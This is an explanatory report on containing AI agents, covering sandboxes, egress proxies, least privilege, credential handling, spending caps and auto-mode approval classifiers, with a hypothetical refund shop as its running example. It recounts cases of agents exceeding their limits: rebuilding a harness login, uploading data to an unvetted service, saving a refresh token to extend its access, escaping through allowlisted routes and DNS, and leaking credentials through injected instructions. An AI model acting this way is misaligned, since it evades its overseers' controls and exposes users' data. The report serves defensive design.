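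Claude Cowork does office work on a desktop computer, and many of its users can't read shell commands. Anthropic therefore gave it a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. This was secure but fragile, because if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either, so it couldn't help the user fix the problem.

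Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts what the code can reach. It also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some need databases or other programs there. This weakens security more, since those servers now run like any other software on the user's computer.

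### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

Microsoft also separated the agent loop from the model's code, but for security rather than reliability. The first version of its Azure SRE Agent kept the harness, tools, credentials and the model's code on one machine, which let the agent read the harness's source code and rebuild its login procedure. Microsoft concluded that more checks inside the harness would not have solved the problem. Code running on the same machine as a check can read, change, stop or bypass it.

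The harness now runs in a trusted environment, and each agent has its own microVM for its code and tools, with only a narrow interface between the two. Inside the microVM, the agent can freely install packages, start programs and inspect files. It can't reach the software that sets up the microVM, attaches its tools, enforces policy or handles credentials, because that software doesn't share a file system with the agent.

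Microsoft chose microVMs over containers so that each agent would have its own kernel. It uses its own service, *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*, which starts the microVMs in under a second, partly by keeping a pool of sandboxes ready in advance.

Even with this separation, Microsoft kept finding gaps. For example, when Microsoft blocked an action in one tool, the agent could still perform it through another route that skipped the check. A tool server could also expand what it offered after Microsoft had connected it, without anyone noticing. Microsoft has closed both of these gaps.

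If the harness and the agent do share a file system, the developer has to protect the files that control the harness. Suppose the shop's harness reads its refund limit from a settings file in the agent's working folder. An overeager agent trying to complete a £60 refund could raise the limit from £50 to £60, and the harness would then apply the new limit to every customer. Code can also escape the sandbox later if the agent writes a command into a file that another program then runs outside the sandbox.

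For this reason, NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block an agent from changing configuration files, even in its own working folder. It says the harness should not let users approve such a change, so anyone who wants it must edit the file by hand. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its own settings and to several files that other programs run automatically.

Settings can also come from an attacker. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. In the most direct case, it read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could include commands to run automatically. A malicious project could therefore run a command before the developer had a chance to refuse. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude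 Code ignore a project's settings until the user accepts. Anthropic now advises developers to treat a newly opened project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

### Which files the agent can read and change

A mount makes a folder on the host available inside a sandbox. Cowork has three mount modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The shop could mount its returns policy read-only, because the agent only needs to consult it. It could mount a folder for draft replies read-write, and the case notes read-write without deletion, so that the agent can add notes but can't delete old ones.

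These modes limit damage but don't rule it out. Blocking deletion stops an agent from deleting files in a mistaken clean-up, but an agent that can write to a file may still be able to replace its contents, so the shop also needs backups. A permitted folder can also contain a link to a folder outside it, so Anthropic warns that a sandbox must follow such links before it checks whether the agent may use a path.

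*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for coding agents. The agent works in a microVM on a copy of the project, and a separate layer records its changes. When the job ends, the changes come out as a list of edits, and a program outside the microVM decides on each file before the real project changes. This suits coding, where the result is a set of files, but it wouldn't help with a refund, which takes effect as soon as the payment service receives the request.

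Read access is easy to overlook because reading a file doesn't damage it. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including files that contain passwords. An agent can leak anything it reads if it also has a way to send data out. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the working folder, except for files the task needs.

### Where the agent can send data

Egress control restricts where an agent can send data, using rules enforced outside the agent. Under a default-deny rule, the agent can reach only the destinations on an approved list, or allowlist. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination and forwards or refuses the connection.

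An incident with no attacker shows why Microsoft wanted such a rule. Its agent received an alert containing a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-reading service on the public internet, uploaded the image and read the result. The image was a test, but the same steps could have sent customer data to a company that Microsoft had never vetted. The agent's instructions prohibited this, but nothing on the network prevented it.

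Microsoft now blocks all destinations by default, at a boundary the model can't change. The agent can still attempt the upload, but the data can't leave. The agent still needs a way to read screenshots, so a developer who blocks the outside service should also provide an approved tool, or the agent may keep looking for another way.

Egress control also helps when the user gives the harmful instruction. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt included routine set-up steps along with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The test used a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, but it shows that the model's own safeguards can fail almost every time.

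Those safeguards depend on comparing the agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. It concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the upload whatever the reason.

The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. When staff shared it on Anthropic's Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

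### What an allowed destination permits

Researchers found a way to get data out of Cowork despite its allowlist of network destinations. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, summarised the attack in January, after the security firm PromptArmor disclosed it. The allowlist included Anthropic's own service, because Cowork can't work without it. Hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

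Anthropic added a second proxy, which passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so requests that use an attacker's account no longer get through. This proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any others. However, the agent's code runs on the same machine, so the proxy gives less protection if that code gains full control of the machine.

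Anthropic describes this as a risk it missed, but it had received some warning. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the flaw first became known in Claude Code in October 2025. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw there but had not fixed it.

Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the allowlist as a grant of capabilities. It had thought of the entries as safe places to send data, but an agent that can reach a service can use every function the service offers. Suppose the shop allows its agent to contact a courier's website to track parcels. If the website also lets visitors leave delivery instructions, an attacker could get the agent to write another customer's address in the instructions, where the attacker could read it.

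One answer is to write narrower rules. Wang and Zheng argue that useful limits often depend on the type of request and the page it goes to, as well as the website's name. The shop could then allow requests that look up a parcel and block those that submit text. But most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it to apply such a rule, which adds set-up work and breaks some tools. By default, Claude Code's proxy can read only the destination's name, and Anthropic warns that allowing a large site such as GitHub can let data leak out.

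Even a narrow rule can't fully control what happens to data after it reaches an allowed service. Ghosh notes that the service may fetch things from other sites on the agent's behalf and pass data to them in the process. For a job as limited as parcel tracking, the shop would do better to keep the agent off the courier's website. It could instead provide a tool that accepts a parcel number and returns the delivery status, with the harness making the request.

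The proxy itself can also fail. Anthropic found that established components, such as hypervisors and gVisor, held up across its products, while its own custom-built allowlist proxy failed. It therefore advises developers to be wary of custom components. Established software can have unknown flaws too. For example, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the agents got out through a commercial package server that was their only permitted network route. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported a flaw in the network filter of another widely used sandbox.

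A filter can also miss an entire type of traffic. Ghosh cites a September 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up website names, which OpenAI's filter did not cover. Ghosh's microVM has no network card and makes no DNS lookups. Every connection goes through a program on the host, which leaves fewer routes for the developer to overlook.

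### How much isolation is worth having

Strict isolation can make an agent less useful, and people may avoid a sandbox that interferes with their work. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 38% ran them in a sandbox, 10% had stopped doing so and 51.5% had never tried. The survey was informal, and its respondents came from Prasakis's contacts and university. A third of them worked in security, so sandboxes may be less common among other users.

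The 33 respondents who had used sandboxes mostly complained about getting networks to work, setting up their tools again and sharing files with the host. But inconvenience explains only part of the low use. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and only about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Turning sandboxes on by default might therefore do more to increase their use than making them easier to work with.

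Isolation can also give an agent more freedom. Adding a boundary produced the 84% fall in Claude Code's permission requests, and Microsoft lets its agent act freely inside the microVM because little of what it does there can affect anything outside. However, isolation makes agents less useful for tasks that need something beyond the boundary. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, Docker doesn't work and most database software can't connect.

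Users can exempt such tools from the sandbox, but an exempted command runs with the user's full access, so a broad exemption can undo much of the protection. If the user exempts a script that the agent can edit, the agent can add any command to the script and run it outside the sandbox. Before exempting a tool, a developer should first try allowing access to only the folder or website it needs.

Anthropic's rule is to isolate an agent more strictly when its user is less able to judge what it is about to do. A developer who can read a shell command can decide whether to let it run outside the sandbox, so a boundary with exceptions may be reasonable. An office worker who can't read the command has no basis for that decision, so the boundary should not depend on their approval. Anthropic considers it a failure either to restrict experts needlessly or to trust other users with decisions they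 can't make.

The rule needs a qualification, because people who can judge an action don't always look at it closely. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, and they still became less careful about approvals within weeks. When an agent runs unattended, nobody is judging its actions. Anthropic says Claude Code's shell sandbox is not enough on its own for such runs and recommends putting the whole agent inside a boundary. Wang and Zheng, who built a process sandbox, still recommend a microVM when potentially hostile code from different customers runs on the same machine.

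The shop's agent reads messages from strangers, and no one checks its code before it runs. It should therefore have a new microVM for each conversation, read-only access to that customer's attachments and no internet connection. The order and refund tools can stay in the harness, outside the microVM. The agent loses little from these limits, because its job rarely requires anything else. But the agent can still ask the harness for a refund, and the microVM doesn't stop that refund from going to the wrong customer.

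## Limiting credentials, authority and spending

To prevent wrongful refunds, the shop also has to limit what the refund tool and the payment account can do. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs.

### From a task to a list of permissions

A developer can work out what access an agent needs by following one ordinary request from start to finish. When a customer reports a cracked kettle, for example, the agent has to find the order, record the complaint, issue a refund and reply. The developer needs to grant a limited permission for each step.

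| Permission | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See this customer's orders from the past 90 days | See other customers' orders or any full card number |
| Edit | Change an order's return status and notes | Change its price, email address or delivery address |
| Refund | Refund an order once, up to $50, to the original card | Choose another card, or refund an order delivered over 30 days ago |
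| Reply | Write to the customer in this conversation | Write to anyone else |
| Duration | Keep this access until the conversation closes, or for 30 minutes at most | Keep any access afterwards |

Most of these limits apply to the details of a tool call. Permission to "use the refund tool" would let the agent pick any order, amount and card. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for checking every call as it happens, including who asked for it, what it would change and which values it would use. A valid login identifies the caller but doesn't show whether that caller may take a particular action.

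The harness should fill in as many details of each tool call as it can, so that the model doesn't choose them. For example, it can add the logged-in customer's number to every order look-up. The payment service already has the original card on record, so the refund tool doesn't need a field for card details. If an attacker plants a fake "head office" notice with instructions to send refunds to a different card, the agent has no way to enter that card.

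Many agents don't support limits this fine-grained. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of IronClaw, an agent that has only four broad permissions for its sandboxed tools.

An agent with more access than it needs can do harm even when its sandbox works as designed. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. They didn't have to escape the sandbox because they already had more access than the task required.

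*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared giving an agent one list of permissions for a whole job with giving it a new list for each task. The test used an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, each weighted by risk. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the total risk weight. Adding a small model that read each task's description and predicted the permissions needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

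However, 23% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this share below 10% while rarely granting unnecessary permissions, and no setting achieved both. The 84.4% is also generous because it counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so an agent with no permissions at all would score 100%.

The shop can avoid most of this difficulty because its agent handles only a few kinds of request, so the developer can write a list for each kind by hand. A handwritten list is also harder to manipulate than a model's prediction. An attacker who can influence a task's description can influence what the model grants, and the shop's customers write the descriptions. In Noyan's results, a single permission, to read the database, accounted for 34% of the remaining risk from unneeded grants, because it covered both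 harmless and confidential records. Noyan concludes that dividing such permissions more finely would now help more than improving the model, so that is where the developer's effort would help most.

Some legitimate requests will still fall outside the list, such as a refund for a $60 toaster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent get extra access only through explicit authorisation, so the harness would pass that refund to a clerk. It is riskier to give the agent a stronger tool for rare cases and trust it to prefer the weaker one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that agents often choose a tool with more privilege than they need, partly because their planning doesn't treat extra privilege as a drawback.

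The developer also has to review the list as a whole, because permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, as Noyan points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026). If the shop let its agent change delivery addresses and send replacements, the agent could send a new kettle to a stranger. Noyan tried banning risky pairs of permissions in advance. When the bans applied to everything a department could do, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments, and nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the pair. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only once the agent has used the first, but has not tested this.

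### Using a credential without holding it

The limits in the table offer little protection if the agent can obtain the key to the payment account. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) observe in *CapSeal* that most agents can read their own keys from a file or a setting, and can therefore reveal them as well as use them. Anyone who gets such a key can use it without going through the harness. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

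The shop's refund tool runs in the harness, so the harness can hold the key and show the model only the result. Programs inside a sandbox are harder to protect because they expect to log in for themselves. A credential proxy solves this by holding the real credential outside the sandbox and adding it to approved requests. If the shop let a program in the sandbox contact the payment service directly, a refund would go like this:

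1. The program asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a string that is useless anywhere except at the proxy.
2. It sends its refund request to the proxy with the handle where the key would normally go.
3. The proxy checks the handle and the request against the limits for this conversation.
4. If both pass, the proxy replaces the handle with a real credential that expires quickly, and forwards the request to the payment service.
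5. The payment service issues the refund, and the proxy returns the confirmation without the credential.

Microsoft's proxy works this way, and existing programs such as the code-sharing tool git can use it without changes. Microsoft puts four restrictions on each handle. It works for only one tool call, so the agent can't save it for later in the session. It works for only one destination, so a handle for one GitHub project fails at every other address on GitHub. It covers only one operation, so permission to upload changes to one branch of a project doesn't include control of the project. It works only once, so repeating the request achieves nothing.

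Microsoft developed this design after its agent replaced an expired GitHub access token by getting a researcher to approve a new login. The agent also saved a refresh token, which a program can exchange for more access tokens without human approval. The original token was short-lived to limit how long the agent had access, and the refresh token removed that limit. Microsoft now issues and renews credentials outside the sandbox, so the agent never receives a token it could save.

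The agent had no hostile purpose, but it needed a person to approve the login, and the researcher approved it. NIST warns that an agent's ability to ask its user for information can become a way to collect passwords. The shop's staff should therefore refuse any login the agent requests, even if it looks routine.

A proxy also has to be the only way to reach the credential. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that such a gateway controls only the tools that go through it, and recommends keeping every secret on the gateway so that a tool that bypasses it can't get them. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy. *Caging the Agents* accepts this risk in its healthcare deployment, where the proxy limits the frequency, destination and size of the agent's requests.

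### Secrets that arrive as data

A proxy protects the credentials an agent logs in with, but an agent can also come across other people's. During one investigation, Microsoft's agent found a password or key that a customer had left in their code. The agent repeated the secret in its report and stored it in memory with a note not to use it.

The note came too late because the secret had already entered the model's context, the text the model works from, and spread to the agent's memory, to other agents on the task and to the investigation notes. The note could at best discourage the agent from using the secret. It couldn't remove the copies or stop someone else from reading them. The customer's routine for replacing old credentials wouldn't cover the copies either, because nobody expects to find a live password in an agent's memory.

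Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool call results before they reach the model. The shop could do the same with customer messages, since people sometimes paste in a card number or password. The filter can detect a card number by its standard format, but it may miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. If a secret gets through, its owner should replace it so that every copy stops working.

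### Borrowed authority

An agent often has more access than the person asking it for help. Suppose a temporary clerk at the shop can look at orders but can't issue refunds. The agent's account can refund any order, so the clerk asks the agent to refund a friend, and the payment service receives a valid request from an authorised account. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a deputy uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) traces the problem to a 1988 paper by Hardy.

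Surapani and colleagues regard prompt injection as a version of the same problem. Someone who plants an instruction has no authority at the shop, but an agent that follows the instruction acts with the authority of the user or the shop. Better passwords don't help in either case, because the agent's identity is genuine.

Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. In terms of sets, an action is allowed only if it belongs to all three of these:

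*allowed actions = caller's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions*

When an agent issues refunds on an employee's behalf, its limit is the lower of the employee's limit and its own account's limit. If the account allows $500, the agent can refund up to $50 on behalf of a clerk whose limit is $50, up to $500 for a manager whose limit is $1,000, and nothing for a temporary clerk who may not issue refunds.

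Customers need slightly different treatment, because they can't issue refunds from the shop's account themselves. But the shop's returns policy entitles each customer to a refund on their own damaged order, so the agent's authority is limited to that entitlement. If a customer asks about a neighbour's order, the agent shouldn't be able to open it, because the customer isn't entitled to a refund on it.

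Microsoft applies the rule before the model starts work, so the agent doesn't need to track what each caller is allowed to do. The caller's role determines which tools the harness attaches, which memory the agent can read or change, and which credentials the proxy will supply.

The rule also applies when one agent passes work to another. If the refund agent asks a second agent to examine a photograph of the crack, the second agent needs only the photograph. It shouldn't receive refund permissions just because the first agent has them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests separate permissions for what an agent may grant to others, since an agent may be competent to do a job without being able to judge which other agents to trust with it. The list should also include permission to approve someone else's access, because an agent that can't read customer records but can approve another agent's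 request to read them has considerable control over those records.

Information that one agent returns to another can also widen authority. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust another agent's report more than the web page or message it is based on, even though an attacker may have written that source. The main agent should therefore give a report on a customer's photograph no more authority than the photograph itself.

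Shared memory creates the same problem with a delay. A clerk might tell the agent that the shop always refunds a certain supplier's customers in full. If the agent saves this as general guidance, it may act on it weeks later in a manager's session, with the manager's higher limit. Microsoft therefore lets ordinary users talk to its agent but not change its shared behaviour. The shop could store notes from each conversation in that customer's record and let only managers add guidance that applies to everyone.

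### Whose identity the agent uses

To apply these limits, the shop's systems need to identify who is acting. An agent can use its user's identity or have one of its own, and developers disagree about which is better.

Letting an agent use the user's identity is quick, and the shop's existing checks still work. If a clerk can't open the payroll, neither can the clerk's agent. There is also no powerful shared account that others could use. But the agent can do everything the clerk can, including things unrelated to the task. If the agent issues a refund, the records show only that the clerk issued it, and the shop can't cut off the agent without locking out the clerk.

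An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions, leave separate records and lose its access without affecting anyone else. It can also answer customers when no employee is logged in. However, if many people share the agent, its account may accumulate all the access any of them needs. A user could then get the agent to do something that user isn't allowed to do, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Someone also has to maintain each account and close it when the agent is no longer used. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a recommendation that every agent have a human owner who approves what it can do.

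Anthropic thinks the answer may be a blend. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay on the host computer, and the virtual machine receives a weaker token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login. NIST also favours giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. This arrangement seems better for the shop because the record of a refund can include both the agent and the customer it acted for, and the harness can use the customer's identity to decide which orders the agent may open.

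NIST has yet to settle the details of how to identify and authorise agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk. NIST now plans a demonstration project, which it wants to turn into a practical guide. In September, it finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens (NIST, 2026).

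The planned project will start with agents inside organisations and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's own AI assistant that logs in with the customer's password and asks the shop for a refund. The shop may soon face this case, and NIST acknowledges that businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from a person. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a solution based on passkeys, the login keys that people keep on their devices. The customer would sign a statement of what the assistant may do, and the assistant would prove its identity with a key held in hardware. The shop can't yet expect customers' assistants to support this proposal.

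### Caps on money, time and computing

Permissions restrict which refunds an agent can issue, but an agent can still do a lot of damage by repeating an allowed action. Suppose a fault makes the agent issue a $50 refund whenever it can, up to a limit of 20 an hour, and nobody notices for 8 hours. The most the shop can lose is

*$50 per refund × 20 refunds per hour × 8 hours = $8,000.*

A daily limit of $500 on total refunds cuts the maximum loss to $500. The agent would reach the limit after ten refunds, in half an hour. The limit should apply to any 24-hour period. If the total resets at midnight, a fault that starts at 10 p.m. could cost $500 before midnight and another $500 afterwards.

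The daily total matters more the longer the fault lasts. Over a week, the hourly limit alone would allow a loss of $168,000, while the daily total would cap it at $3,500.

A cap also has to be high enough for ordinary business. A shop with 500 requests a day might issue $500 of legitimate refunds by midday. A $500 daily cap would suit a staged release in which the agent handles 5% of requests, or about 25 a day, and the shop could raise the cap as the agent takes on more. When the agent reaches the cap, the harness should send further requests to a clerk. Otherwise an attacker could use up the day's total and leave honest customers without refunds.

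A cap on total refunds is harder to enforce than a limit on each refund. Surapani and colleagues list limits across many calls among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents' access, because most existing checks evaluate one call at a time. Suppose the day's refunds stand at $460 and ten conversations each request a $40 refund at once. If each check reads $460 before any refund goes through, all ten pass and the total reaches $860. The harness can prevent this by reserving each amount in a shared total before it sends the refund. All the shop's agents have to draw on that total, or one agent could get around the cap by passing work to another.

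Run time and computing cost also need caps, since an agent can get stuck in a loop without issuing any refunds. Long runs are disproportionately expensive because the harness resends the growing prompt at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, a run of 10 steps sends 55,000 tokens in total and a run of 100 steps sends about 5 million. That is about 92 times as many, though providers may charge less for recently processed text. The shop's agent normally costs $0.30 per request, so the harness might stop a run at $2 or after 10 minutes and pass the conversation to a clerk.

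None of these caps measures the harm from disclosed data. An agent that sends one customer's address to another spends almost nothing and may need only a single call. A spending cap wouldn't have helped when an attacker got files out of Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service, because the loss was the files themselves. Limiting how many records the agent can read would reduce such a leak, but disclosing a single record, such as the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, can do serious harm.

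Refund caps also don't limit other costly actions. If the shop allowed its agent to change delivery addresses, one edit could send a $300 order to a thief without adding to the refund total.

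## Deciding which actions need approval

Changing a delivery address is harmless if the customer has moved, but it costs the shop $300 if a thief requested the change. Permissions and caps can't distinguish these cases because the agent makes the same tool call in both. If the shop wants to allow address changes, a person or an automated check has to examine each one before the agent makes it.

### What people do with approval prompts

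The simplest arrangement is to ask a person for approval before every action. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a larger task. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop reading them.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that tired users have stopped checking requests carefully. If 10 in every 10,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. A user who approves 97% rejects 300, which might include all 10 dangerous requests or none of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its Codex agent, which doesn't get tired, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

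The 39% figure is a little more informative because it shows that users push back on some requests. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and someone who rejects a plan may just want the work done differently.

Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. Trębacz and colleagues saw similar habits at OpenAI, where one user had pre-approved a command that launches Codex in "yolo" mode. Constant prompting can therefore lead to less oversight of an agent than occasional prompting would.

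### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands were never run. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode made on the same commands.

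The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both blocked 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
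|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Six commands are limited evidence, but they suggest that asking a person to recheck everything a classifier allows would add little.

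Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the decline, but not why the testers' rate was so low at the start. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

This is the main weakness of the study, because a developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the classifier probably caught them more easily than it would catch borderline actions. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-positive rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the post that announced auto mode as the default.

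Anthropic also studied sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

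People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven.

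The conditions were easier than in Anthropic's study. There were only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and rejection was the right response to more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many routine ones, which is closer to the work of a clerk who approves refunds all day.

A second group in Yan's study saw only the ten actions that a model had passed on. These included all seven bad actions, and the group blocked 53.9% of the bad ones. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore didn't make people noticeably more careful, although the session may have been too short to cause much fatigue.

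A third group, of 35 participants, wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 40% of actions beyond the task, the least of any group. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. Only 10 participants chose "never" for private data, although it would have blocked every unwanted reading without blocking anything useful.

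"Ask" is less cautious than it looks, because it only postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to say yes. The shop should therefore allow or block as many cases as it can in advance, and ask a clerk only when the clerk can help, for example by looking at the photograph of the crack.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, describes auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions. It handles each tool call in a fixed order:

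1. **The user's rules.** A deny rule blocks the call, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule brings up a prompt. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one covering every Python command.
2. **Routine actions.** Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without consulting the classifier, apart from a few exceptions such as protected settings files. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers can review these edits later in their version history.
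3. **A fast filter.** Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block if in doubt.
4. **A slower check.** If the filter flags the call, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Most calls pass the filter, so few incur the cost of this step.
5. **The response to a block.** The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

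That last step works differently when nobody is there to ask. In March, Anthropic described ending an unattended run at this point. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the run continue. The shop's agent usually works unattended, and an agent that has been blocked three times in a row is probably confused or under attack, so the shop would do better to end the run and pass the conversation to a clerk.

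The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, in the current version, the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker may have written them. A separate check scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

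Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made the classifier do worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. With the chosen design, however, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent got that ID from a database or made it up.

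The classifier is strict about what counts as user authorisation. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. To clear a block, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch whose history the push would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. A user can forbid something in conversation ("don't push"), but the prohibition is lost if Claude Code later condenses the conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

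The shop can't copy this part of Claude Code's design, which relies on the person typing having the authority to approve actions. The refund agent's messages come from customers, so a classifier that treated them as authorisation would approve a refund just because a customer asked for it. The shop's classifier should use the returns policy to decide which refunds are authorised, and treat the customer's message as a claim to check.

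### Error rates by stage

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic published these rates for auto mode in March 2026.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
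| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. There were only 52 of these actions, so the 17% is a rough estimate.

Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 tool calls are dangerous. At the rates for both stages, the classifier blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless calls (0.4%) and about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones (83%), so about 2 dangerous calls get through.

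| | Harmless calls | Dangerous calls |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | about 40 | about 8 |
| Allowed | about 9,950 | about 2 |

The classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless calls, but these are so much more common than dangerous calls that five out of six blocks are mistakes. It approves 99.5% of all calls, more than the human users did, while catching most of the dangerous ones.

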